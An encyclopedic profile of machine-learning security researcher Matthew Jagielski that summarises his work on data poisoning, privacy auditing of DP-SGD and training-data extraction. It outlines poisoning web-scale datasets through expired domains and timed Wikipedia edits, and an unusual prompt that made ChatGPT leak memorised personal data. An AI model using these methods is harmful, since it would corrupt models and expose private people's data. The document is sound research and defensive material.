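# Matthew Jagielski: career and research in machine learning security

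## Career, collaborators and awards

Matthew Jagielski is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. He studies how attackers can corrupt a model through its training data, and how much of that data the trained model leaks. He received his doctorate from Northeastern University in Boston in 2021 and then worked at Google. Since October 2025, he has listed Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as his affiliation on papers.

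Jagielski has written nearly all of his papers with collaborators. The bibliographic database CSAuthors lists at least 68 papers from 2018 to 2025 on its page *Matthew Jagielski*. A similar list, dblp's *Matthew Jagielski*, runs to May 2025 and includes only one paper he wrote alone, a 2023 note on interpreting measurements from canaries (examples that researchers plant in training data to measure leakage). In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually led the work. Jagielski is first author on ten of the 39 conference and journal entries in dblp, but three of those ten list their authors alphabetically, so his position on them is not evidence that he led them.

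### Basic concepts

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. Companies collect much of their training data from the open web, so controlling a few web pages can be enough.

Membership inference means determining whether a given example was in a model's training data. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, knowing that a person's record was among them reveals something about that person's health. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, describe a popular method called the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains "shadow" models, some with the example in their data and some without it, and records how each group behaves on that example. The attacker then computes how much more likely the real model's behavior would be in the first group than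 in the second. A high ratio suggests that the example was in the training data.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. In its simplest form the definition covers a randomized procedure M and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. For every set S of possible outputs it requires

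Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0.1, one person's presence can raise the probability of any result by about 11 percent at most. At ε = 8 the permitted factor is nearly 3,000, and the formula on its own promises very little. The standard way to train a neural network with such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on every update and adds random noise. (For DP-SGD the definition also allows a small probability that the limit fails.)

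Membership inference can test a stated privacy guarantee. If an attacker can tell members of the training set from non-members more reliably than ε permits, the stated ε is wrong. In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks a training procedure in this way to find the minimum amount it leaks.

Memorization is a model's retention of specific training examples, as opposed to general patterns. Researchers have no single test for it, and different tests can give different answers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The open model OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question that also appears in its training data, with the same correct answer but different wrong ones. A character-by-character comparison of the two texts gave a similarity of 0.699, well below the commonly used threshold of 0.9, so the question would not count as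 memorized. A comparison by meaning, using a second neural network, gave 0.986, above the paper's threshold of 0.95. The researchers chose that threshold by hand after looking at samples, so it is also open to dispute.

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a model's behavior or weights by querying it. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attackers who want a copy that gives the right answers and attackers who want one that agrees with the original on every input, including where the original is wrong.

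### Doctorate at Northeastern

Professors Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, who co-direct the Network and Distributed Systems Security Lab (NDS2), jointly supervised Jagielski. According to Oprea's faculty profile at the Khoury College of Computer Sciences, the lab builds distributed systems and network protocols with a focus on security, availability and performance. Oprea, who had come to Northeastern in 2016 after nine years at RSA Laboratories, applied machine learning to attack detection, while Nita-Rotaru worked on the resilience of network protocols. Jagielski's early papers divide roughly between these two areas.

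Jagielski and Nita-Rotaru also worked together on networks, including on a short 2018 paper, *Threat Detection for Collaborative Adaptive Cruise Control in Connected Cars*, which lists Jagielski first in alphabetical order. This kind of cruise control sets a car's speed partly from other cars' radio messages, which lets the car follow more closely but also means that a false message can affect how it drives. Hengyi Liang led a second paper on connected vehicles that year, with Jagielski and Nita-Rotaru among the co-authors.

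He then joined a project, led by Shan Chen, that compared two ways to open a secure connection on the internet. One is TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and it runs on top of a separate protocol that delivers the data. The other is QUIC, which handles both encryption and delivery. The work appeared at the ESORICS conference in 2019 and in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2021. Nita-Rotaru had been publishing on QUIC's security since 2015, so Jagielski, then a student, was joining an established line of research.

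Jagielski's machine learning papers began in 2018 with a study of data poisoning, which he led and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy with both supervisors as coauthors. In 2019 he coauthored a paper, led by Ambra Demontis, on why an attack built against one model often works against another. He also coauthored *Differentially Private Fair Learning* that year, whose seven authors are also listed alphabetically. He was first author of a privacy audit of DP-SGD in 2020 and of a paper on a second poisoning attack in 2021.

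His link with Google began before he finished his degree. On the model-extraction paper, which first circulated in September 2019, he is listed under both Northeastern and Google Research, and his four co-authors under Google Research alone. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Nicolas Papernot, became regular collaborators.

### Google and Anthropic

Jagielski received his doctorate in 2021, according to the alumni lists of Oprea and the NDS2 lab. Oprea's list gives his first position as Google Research and the lab's list gives it as "Google AI", but these are two names for the same organization. He worked in Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, until Google merged it with the London laboratory DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

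There he was a research scientist on the team of Andreas Terzis, who co-authored several of his papers on poisoning and privacy. On his homepage, Jagielski lists his research topics as privacy auditing, memorization in generative models, data poisoning and model stealing. In the summer of 2023, he and Papernot hosted a student researcher, Karan Chadha. The next year, Chadha led *Auditing Private Prediction*, a paper he co-authored with both hosts, at the machine learning conference ICML.

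Since leaving Oprea's laboratory, Jagielski has written papers with each of her students Harsh Chaudhari, John Abascal and Giorgio Severi. The most recent of these on her publication list is a 2026 conference paper on privacy attacks against models that learn several tasks at once, with Abascal as first author. Oprea spent the academic year 2022–2023 on sabbatical at Google Research.

Jagielski probably moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic between May and October 2025, judging by the affiliations on his papers. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, May 2025) lists him at Google DeepMind. An October 2025 paper by Barbero and colleagues lists him at Anthropic, with a note that he did the work while at Google DeepMind. *Curation Leaks* (March 2026) lists him at Anthropic with no such note. His homepage still names Google DeepMind, but its latest news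 item is from December 2023, so it is poor evidence for anything after that.

*Curation Leaks* applies one of Jagielski's oldest interests to a new setting. Dariush Wahdany of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany led the paper, and had previously led another with Jagielski on differential privacy. *Curation Leaks* examines how private images can leak even when a model never trains on them. A hospital, for example, might use a small set of private images only as a guide for picking similar images from a large public pool, then train a model on the public images alone.

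Wahdany and colleagues attacked this scheme at every stage. In one common version, each public image gets a score equal to its highest similarity to any private image. A single private image determines that score, so an attacker with a list of candidates can work out which one it was. They also used the likelihood ratio attack, with shadow selections of data in place of shadow models. Because any one private image has little effect across a pool of up to 12.8 million public images, they looked only at the public image whose result changes most when the private image is present. They took this idea from a 2023 study of membership inference that Jagielski led.

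TRAK, a rival selection method, hides individuals better because it averages over the whole private set. This protection fails when the private set is small, and small private sets are much of the reason for using public data. Attacking the final model, rather than the scores or the list of chosen images, required planting a few specially made samples in the public pool beforehand. That is a stronger assumption than passive observation, but not an absurd one for data from the web. Versions of the selection methods with differential privacy reduced the leakage, but the paper largely leaves open how much less useful they are.

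### Collaborators

Five people have often co-authored papers with Jagielski. The table counts the conference and journal entries in dblp, up to May 2025, that each person shares with him.

| Collaborator | Entries shared with Jagielski | First author on |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | 18 | 8 |
| Florian Tramèr | 16 | 1 |
| Milad Nasr | 13 | 3 |
| Katherine Lee | 8 | 0 |
| Thomas Steinke | 4 | 1 |

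The counts overlap, as Carlini, Tramèr, Nasr and Lee all co-wrote four of the papers with Jagielski. These collaborations are better understood as the work of one loose group than as five separate partnerships.

Carlini is the central figure in the group. He was first author on its best-known papers on training-data extraction (recovering training examples from a model by querying it) and on its work on poisoning web-scale datasets. Two of the eight papers in the table list their authors alphabetically, one on extracting a network's weights with methods from cryptanalysis and one on measuring memorization in language models. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in early 2025, some months before Jagielski's affiliation changed, and explained his decision publicly. According to Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, he left partly because he was frustrated by obstacles to publishing research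 after the merger with Brain. Carlini was speaking only for himself, not explaining Jagielski's move. A profile from the AI safety training program MATS, *Nicholas Carlini*, describes him as a research scientist at Anthropic who studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models".

Tramèr was at ETH Zurich in May 2025. His work with Jagielski covers most of the same topics, with a particular focus on how one kind of attack can help another. He led *Truth Serum* (2022), in which the attacker poisons a model to make it leak other people's data. Edoardo Debenedetti, also of ETH Zurich, led a related paper with both of them on privacy leaks from the systems around a model, such as its filters.

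Jagielski's work with Nasr and Steinke is mostly on privacy auditing, though Nasr also led a large study of training-data extraction from commercial chatbots. The three wrote one prize-winning paper without other co-authors. Author order is only a rough guide, since a later paper, *The Last Iterate Advantage*, lists Steinke first on the 2024 preprint and Nasr first on the version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Nasr was affiliated with Google DeepMind in May 2025.

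Lee's papers with Jagielski are mostly about memorization, from the first extraction of text from a large language model in 2020 to work on whether models forget what they have memorized. She is the last author, a position that often goes to a senior researcher, on both the chatbot study and a 2024 paper about machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Another frequent co-author, Christopher Choquette-Choo, had moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI by October 2025, so he and Jagielski, formerly colleagues, now work for competing companies.

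### Awards and workshops

Jagielski lists three awards on his homepage. All date from 2023, and all went to papers that someone else led.

Jagielski's most recent award is an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. The paper, led by Steinke with Nasr and Jagielski as the only co-authors, presents a way to audit a training procedure without training the model many times. In August 2023, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* won a best paper award at the USENIX Security Symposium. That paper, led by Nasr with eight authors in total, describes audits whose measured leakage comes close to the theoretical limit. Jagielski's own first paper on auditing came out in 2020, before both of these.

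The third went to an older paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which Carlini led and which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021. It was runner-up for the Caspar Bowden award at the 2023 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. Jagielski was fourth of its twelve authors, who also included Oprea.

In June 2023, Jagielski and Lishan Yang co-chaired DSML, a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, in Porto, Portugal. He also edited the proceedings of AISec 2024, the seventeenth ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, with Maura Pintor and Xinyun Chen. The workshop was held in Salt Lake City. He and Pintor had both worked on the 2019 paper on why attacks carry over from one model to another, when he was still a student.

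## Poisoning training data and testing privacy guarantees

### Poisoning a regression model

Jagielski's first study of poisoning, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), dealt with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of known quantities. It examined how much damage an attacker could do by adding false records to the training data.

The attacker has to solve one optimization problem wrapped around another. Whoever trains the model fits it to all the data, real and false, by choosing the parameters θ that minimize a training loss L. The attacker chooses the false records so that the model fitted in this way does badly on clean data:

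maximize W(D′, θ\*) over D_p, where θ\* minimizes L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

Here D_tr is the real training data, D_p is the set of false records, and W is the model's error on clean data D′. The problem is hard because changing a false record also changes the fitted model. For linear regression, calculus gives an exact formula for how the fitted model changes when one record does. The attacker can therefore adjust each false record in the direction that raises the error fastest, refit the model, and repeat until the error stops growing.

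Older attacks of this kind targeted classifiers, where the label is a category that the attacker chooses once and keeps fixed. In regression the label is a number, so Jagielski and colleagues adjusted it along with the poisoned record's other values. This change and better starting points produced up to 6.83 times the error of an older attack adapted to regression. They also tried a faster attack that draws records with the same mean and covariance as the real data and pushes their values to the extremes. It was usually somewhat weaker than the full attack, but on one dataset it took about a tenth of a second, while the full attack took more than five minutes.

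The tests used 1,400 records from each of three public datasets, covering patients on the blood thinner warfarin, loans from the Lending Club platform, and house sales. False records made up 4 to 20 percent of the training data. In the worst case, the model's mean squared error rose by a factor of 155.7. With LASSO, a common form of regression, 20 percent poisoning changed the median patient's predicted warfarin dose by 139 percent. At 8 percent poisoning, half the patients saw a change of about 75 percent. These poisoning rates require an attacker to control a large share of the dataset, though that may be easier for one who can submit readings to a crowdsourced medical system.

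The same paper proposed a defense called TRIM, which assumes the defender knows, at least roughly, how many records are false and therefore how many (n) are genuine.

1. Pick n records at random and fit a model to them.
2. Compute the model's error on every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest errors and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

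Some false records may remain, but only those close to the model's predictions, and these do little harm. The procedure always ends, because each round lowers the loss and there are only finitely many ways to choose n records. In practice it took a few dozen rounds at most.

TRIM brought the error to within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's, or below it, for the two main types of regression tested. Older methods from robust statistics did much worse. Huber regression, for example, had more than three times the error of the undefended model on the house data. These methods look for outliers, but the attack produces records that resemble ordinary ones.

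The theoretical guarantee for TRIM is weaker than these results. If there are 20 false records for every 100 genuine ones, the best solution to TRIM's optimization problem has an error at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss, measured on a subset of at least 80 percent of the genuine records. But TRIM can settle on a worse solution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The tests also used an attack designed for undefended regression, so an attacker who knew about TRIM might do better.

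### Poisoning data from the open web

Like hundreds of other papers on poisoning, the 2018 paper assumed that the attacker could get false records into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this to the very large datasets used to train modern models.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them separately, sometimes years later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve different images from the old addresses.

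At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset studied. Because COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains the day it came out in August 2022. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

Poisoning much less than 0.01 percent of a training dataset can be enough for an attack to succeed. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, after replacing 1,000 of them (0.00025 percent). They couldn't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already suited the attack. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60 percent of cases. In a second experiment, they tried to make a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

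To learn whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each. They logged the requests and returned only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

A second attack exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many training datasets use instead of the live site. An attacker can predict when the snapshot will reach a given article and edit the article just before then, so the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would probably reduce the figure.

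The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets in the original study. Six of the datasets now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. They also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the download requests they saw.

The hash check stops the expired-domain attack but discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes. This loss may discourage adoption. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper first circulated, had no hashes.

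### Using poisoning to measure privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a trained model. A poisoner tries to change the model as much as possible with a few records, so a good poisoning attack is also a good test of that limit. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used poisoning attacks to audit DP-SGD.

At each step, DP-SGD takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the model's weights that would most improve its fit to that example. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit, combines the gradients, adds Gaussian noise scaled to that limit, and updates the weights. A mathematical proof then converts the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps into ε, an upper bound on privacy leakage. The true leakage could be much lower, and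 people have used this to justify training with a large ε.

An audit gives a lower bound. Suppose dataset D contains a canary and D′ is the same dataset without it. The auditor trains a model on one of them, and an attacker guesses from the model whether the canary was there. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers yes. The probability of a model in S is the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) when training uses D, and the false-positive rate (FPR) when it uses D′. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy, with δ as the small allowance for failure, gives

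TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If δ = 0 and an attacker detects the canary 50 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, either the proof or the code would be wrong.

That calculation assumes the two rates are known exactly, but the auditor can only estimate them by training many models, so a valid audit uses a pessimistic value for each. With 500 models of each kind and 99 percent confidence, the bound in this example falls from 3.9 to about 2.75. The number of models also limits how large an ε the audit can show. Jagielski and colleagues calculated that with 500 models of each kind the limit is 4.54, even if the attacker is right every time.

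Jagielski and his coauthors also needed a better attack, because standard poisoning relies on examples with very large gradients, which clipping shortens. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a standard attack gave a bound of at most 0.11 even when DP-SGD added no noise and so guaranteed no privacy. The new attack places its canary in the direction in which the real data vary least, where even a small change to the model is noticeable.

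On the clothing images, the attack gave lower bounds on ε of 0.15, 0.89 and 2.43 for a small neural network that always started from the same weights. The corresponding proven upper bounds were 1, 4 and 16. In most of the main tests, the upper bound was less than about 12 times the lower bound. Earlier mathematical work had reduced the proven ε for DP-SGD by more than a factor of 1,000 compared with a naive analysis, and these results rule out another improvement on that scale.

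The remaining gap could mean that the proof overstated the privacy loss or that the attack was too weak to reveal it. The proof holds for any starting weights, so it doesn't account for the privacy that randomizing them may add. In the paper's experiments, starting the network from random instead of fixed weights lowered the best bound at a proven ε of 8 from 1.90 to 0.53, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

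Poisoning can also increase the leakage itself, as in *Truth Serum*, the paper led by Tramèr.

### Audits with fewer training runs

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) greatly narrowed the gap between audit results and the proven ε for one kind of attacker. Previous audits had come close to the proven ε only by training thousands of models on artificial datasets.

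Their main idea was to use the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds. The inequality above applies to any kind of randomness, but for Gaussian noise it gives a tight bound only when the attacker's errors are extremely rare. An auditor may need millions of observations to measure rates that low. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, the auditor can estimate the whole bell curve from common results and use it to calculate how often rare ones occur.

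The attacker with rates of 50 percent and 1 percent is telling apart two bell curves whose centers are about 2.33 standard deviations apart. With Gaussian noise, that separation means an ε of about 12 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 3.9 from the general formula. In the paper's own comparison, 1,000 observations gave a tight estimate that had previously required 100 million.

The auditor also gets many observations from each training run by watching every update. At each step, it computes one update with a canary gradient and one without, then measures how far each points in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the measurements center on 1 with the canary and 0 without it. Two training runs provide enough measurements, and the auditor uses known rules for combining privacy losses to convert the single-step result into an ε for the whole run.

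On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this gave a lower bound of 5.80 or 7.09, depending on the statistical method, at a proven ε of 8. Earlier techniques gave 3.63 to 5.07 on the same model. So the proven bound is close to exact, even on ordinary data, for an attacker who sees every update and can insert a gradient. Such an attacker is realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model.

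A tight audit can also catch programming errors. Nasr and colleagues deliberately introduced several bugs into DP-SGD while still claiming ε = 1.27. When the code added slightly too little noise, their audit detected the problem at a true ε of 1.57, while older methods missed it even when the true ε was 2.17. They also tested code that drew its noise from only 100 possible values, because a similar bug had appeared in an official example for JAX, a widely used software library. The audit probably wouldn't catch some mistakes, such as errors in how the code selects its batches.

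Audits give much weaker bounds when the attacker sees only the finished model. Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 models and reached a bound of only about 1.6 at a proven ε of 8. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), Annamalai and De Cristofaro got closer to the proven value by choosing the worst possible starting weights. At a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on a dataset of handwritten digits and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. This fits the 2020 finding about random starting weights.

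Even two training runs are too many for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023; authors listed in reverse alphabetical order) reduced the number to one. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by how well the model fits it, then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. The auditor can decline to guess about the rest.

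Before training, the odds that a given canary is included are even. If δ is zero, differential privacy allows the model to shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, the odds of 9 to 1 suggest an ε of about ln 9, or 2.2. After allowing for luck, the lower bound at 95 percent confidence is about 1.6. If 900 of 1,000 guesses were right, it would be about 2.0.

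Other researchers had already tested many canaries in one model, but they had no proof that the results were valid, because guesses about the same model aren't independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the test is valid if an independent coin flip decides whether to include each canary. As long as δ is small, the number of correct guesses obeys the same bound as if each guess came from its own training run.

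The shortcut produces looser bounds. The table compares the three audits at a proven ε of 4. The 2020 audit used a smaller network and simpler images than the other two, so the comparison is rough.

| Audit | Year | Models trained | What the attacker sees | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 2020 | 2,000 | Final model | 0.89 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 2023 | 2 | Every update | 3.40 |
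| Steinke and colleagues | 2023 | 1 | Every update | 1.8 |

Later papers help to explain the loss. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) points out that one-run audits can't use the strongest membership inference attacks, because those require training shadow models. According to *UniAud* (2025), the audits also lose power as the number of canaries grows, partly because real examples depend on one another. The paper adds that they are much looser when the auditor sees only the final model. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats an audit as a message sent over a noisy channel and works out when a single run can succeed.

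One way to tighten the bounds is to arrange canaries in groups and train on one from each, a 2024 scheme described in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025). The auditor must then pick the right canary out of the whole group, which is harder to do by luck. Another way is to assume Gaussian noise, as in the two-run audit, and estimate the separation between the bell curves.

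A high lower bound shows that a system leaks, but a low one does not prove that it is private, because the attack may have been poor. Jagielski and his co-authors acknowledged this in 2020, when they wrote that nobody can hope to anticipate all future attacks.

### Private data used only for selection

These audits check for leaks from a model's training data. *Curation Leaks* examines leaks from private images used only to choose public images for training. In tests on six datasets, Wahdany and colleagues found that information about the private images leaked through the selection scores, the list of chosen images and the final model.

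The scores are the easiest target, especially under the simpler method, which scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. If a public image scores 0.83, a candidate whose similarity to it is exactly 0.83 was probably in the private set. A candidate with a similarity of 0.91 can't have been, because it would have raised the score to at least 0.91. The attacker combines this evidence across the whole public pool. TRAK averages its scores, so the attacker instead solves a system of equations to find the set of images that best fits them.

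The list of chosen images reveals less, since it shows only whether each public image was chosen. For the simpler method, the attacker can guess private sets, run the selection on each, and drop those whose results fit the real list badly. Different private sets can produce the same list, so this doesn't always identify the right one.

Many private images aren't the closest match for any public image, so under the simpler method they don't affect the scores and an attacker can't detect them. The attack on the final model therefore needs planted images, which Wahdany and colleagues designed to be selected only if a particular private image was present. They cited the work on expired domains as evidence that a real attacker could plant such images.

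All of the attacks assume that the attacker already has a list of candidate images and knows both the public pool and the selection method. That is a standard assumption in membership inference, but it means the attacks test known images for membership and don't reconstruct unknown ones.

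## Recovering training data and weights from trained models

### Text from GPT-2

Training-data extraction is harder than membership inference because the attacker has no candidate examples to test and must get them from the model. Early attempts worked on small models in artificial conditions. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages. Many researchers had assumed that such a model memorized very little, because it predicted new text almost as well as its training text.

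The researchers first generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A third started without a prompt, a third had extra randomness in the opening words, and a third continued short snippets from the web.

They then ranked the samples by signs of memorization. High probability under GPT-2 was a poor sign by itself, because the model also gave high probability to dull text such as a single repeated phrase. A better sign was a probability much higher than expected from a second measure, such as the text's probability under a smaller version of GPT-2 or how well the file-compression program zlib compressed it. A random string of digits compresses badly, so if GPT-2 gives it high probability, the string was probably in the training data.

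Finally, they picked 1,800 high-ranking samples, searched the web for exact matches, and had OpenAI check the samples against the training data. This confirmed that 604 were memorized. Most were news, log files, licenses and similar text, but 46 samples other than news contained people's names, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The model also reproduced six usernames from a chat log that appeared in only one training document. Jagielski helped define memorization for the paper and sort the candidates by hand.

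The figure of 604 is a very loose lower bound, since nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples. A smaller experiment gave more evidence about why models memorize text, using a training document that contained many web addresses, some of them repeated. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every address tested that occurred at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none.

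### How much models memorize

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, using a test that requires access to the training data. A text s is extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows a k-token passage p in the training data and the model, given p and always choosing its most likely next token, outputs exactly s. In the main tests, s was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

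They applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called The Pile. Extraction rose steadily with the logarithm of three quantities:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that were extractable.
- **Duplication.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times.
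- **Prompt length.** The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450.

These percentages come from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with repeated text, so they don't describe the whole dataset. Using a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of The Pile.

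To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The pattern was much weaker in OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlaps with The Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because OPT's data was carefully curated or because it differed from The Pile.

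### What models forget

Those two studies tested finished models, but *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) followed what happens to a memorized example as training continues on other data.

Jagielski and colleagues defined forgetting by the success of a privacy attack. A training procedure forgets an example to level α after k steps if, k steps after it last used the example, a given attack succeeds at a rate of no more than α. For an attack that guesses between "present" and "absent", α = 50 percent means that the attacker does no better than a coin flip. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) had used the term differently, counting a forgetting event each time a model began to misclassify a training example that it had previously classified correctly.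 That count is a poor measure of privacy, since a model can misclassify an example and still carry detectable traces of it.

To measure this, they trained one model on ordinary data and another on the same data plus some canaries, which were unusual examples that a model could learn only by memorizing them. They used such examples because they wanted to study bad cases rather than typical ones. They then continued training both models without the canaries and checked at intervals how well an attack could still detect the canaries.

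For images the attack was membership inference. For speech and text, the attacker ranked all the possible canaries by how well the model fitted them, and the researchers computed a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary).

Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech recognition model trained on 20 copies of each canary, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps after the model last trained on them, making the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on. In an image classifier, the attack's precision fell to about 65 percent only after ten passes over the data.

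The result for text is less informative because there was little memorization to lose. The language model had only 110 million parameters, and exposure peaked at about 2, compared with a baseline of 1.

Repetition slowed forgetting the most. Images used ten times were easier to detect after 20,000 steps than images used once were after 200. Models also forgot hard examples, which even a fully trained model fits badly, more slowly than easy ones. Model size had little effect over the range tested.

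Jagielski and colleagues traced forgetting to randomness in training. If training had no randomness, an attacker who knew the full dataset and the order in which the model saw it could rerun training with and without one example and see which result matched the real model. The two results would never become exactly equal, so the example would always be detectable. In a test on a small model trained on clothing images, this attack was still 97 percent accurate after dozens more passes over the data. A real attacker doesn't know the order, and variation from the order of the data gradually hides the effect of any one example.

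The paper proves this for a much simpler task, estimating the average of data drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance Σ. Two training runs start from the same point. The first step uses an example v in one run and its opposite, −v, in the other, and both runs then take k steps on randomly drawn data. Rényi divergence measures how easily an observer can tell the two runs apart. At order a, it is at most

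(2a / k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Ten times as many steps therefore reduce the bound to a tenth. The term vᵀΣ⁻¹v is larger when v is unusual for the data, which is consistent with hard examples fading more slowly. A neural network is far more complicated than an average, so the theorem supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for real models.

Training on more data doesn't always make a model forget earlier examples. Jagielski and colleagues built a dataset with three natural groups and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide it into two clusters. A single outlier determined which groups merged, and later data never reversed that result.

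The findings suggest that, in large models, data used once early in training is somewhat better protected than data used near the end. As with privacy audits, though, a stronger attack might still find traces of the early data, and the authors warned against relying on forgetting in place of differential privacy.

### Extraction from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gave reason for caution about how much forgetting protects training data. The researchers studied gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had trained it on a huge body of text and then trained it further to behave as a chat assistant.

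The model seemed to leak almost no training data under ordinary prompting. The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made it produce text resembling web pages instead of chat replies, and it emitted training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Some contained personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

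OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. This test misses many memorized passages. When they searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found matches for 150, but the collection had matches for only 70.

The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30, and gave the company 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried.

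The 2022 test would have missed most of this memorization. When the researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo the openings of 1,000 passages that it had already reproduced, it completed only 3.5 percent of them. A related model with no conversational training completed 75 percent. The memorized text had survived conversational training, but the model's chat behavior mostly kept it from appearing. Nasr and colleagues noted that forgetting can take several passes over the data, whereas conversational training is usually far shorter than the initial training.

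### What counts as extraction

All of these extraction studies looked for exact copies. Barbero and colleagues argued that this is the wrong standard for alignment data, the examples that developers prepare to teach a model to follow instructions, behave safely or solve math problems. A competitor would want the problems and solutions, not their exact wording. Jagielski gave feedback on the project and helped write the paper.

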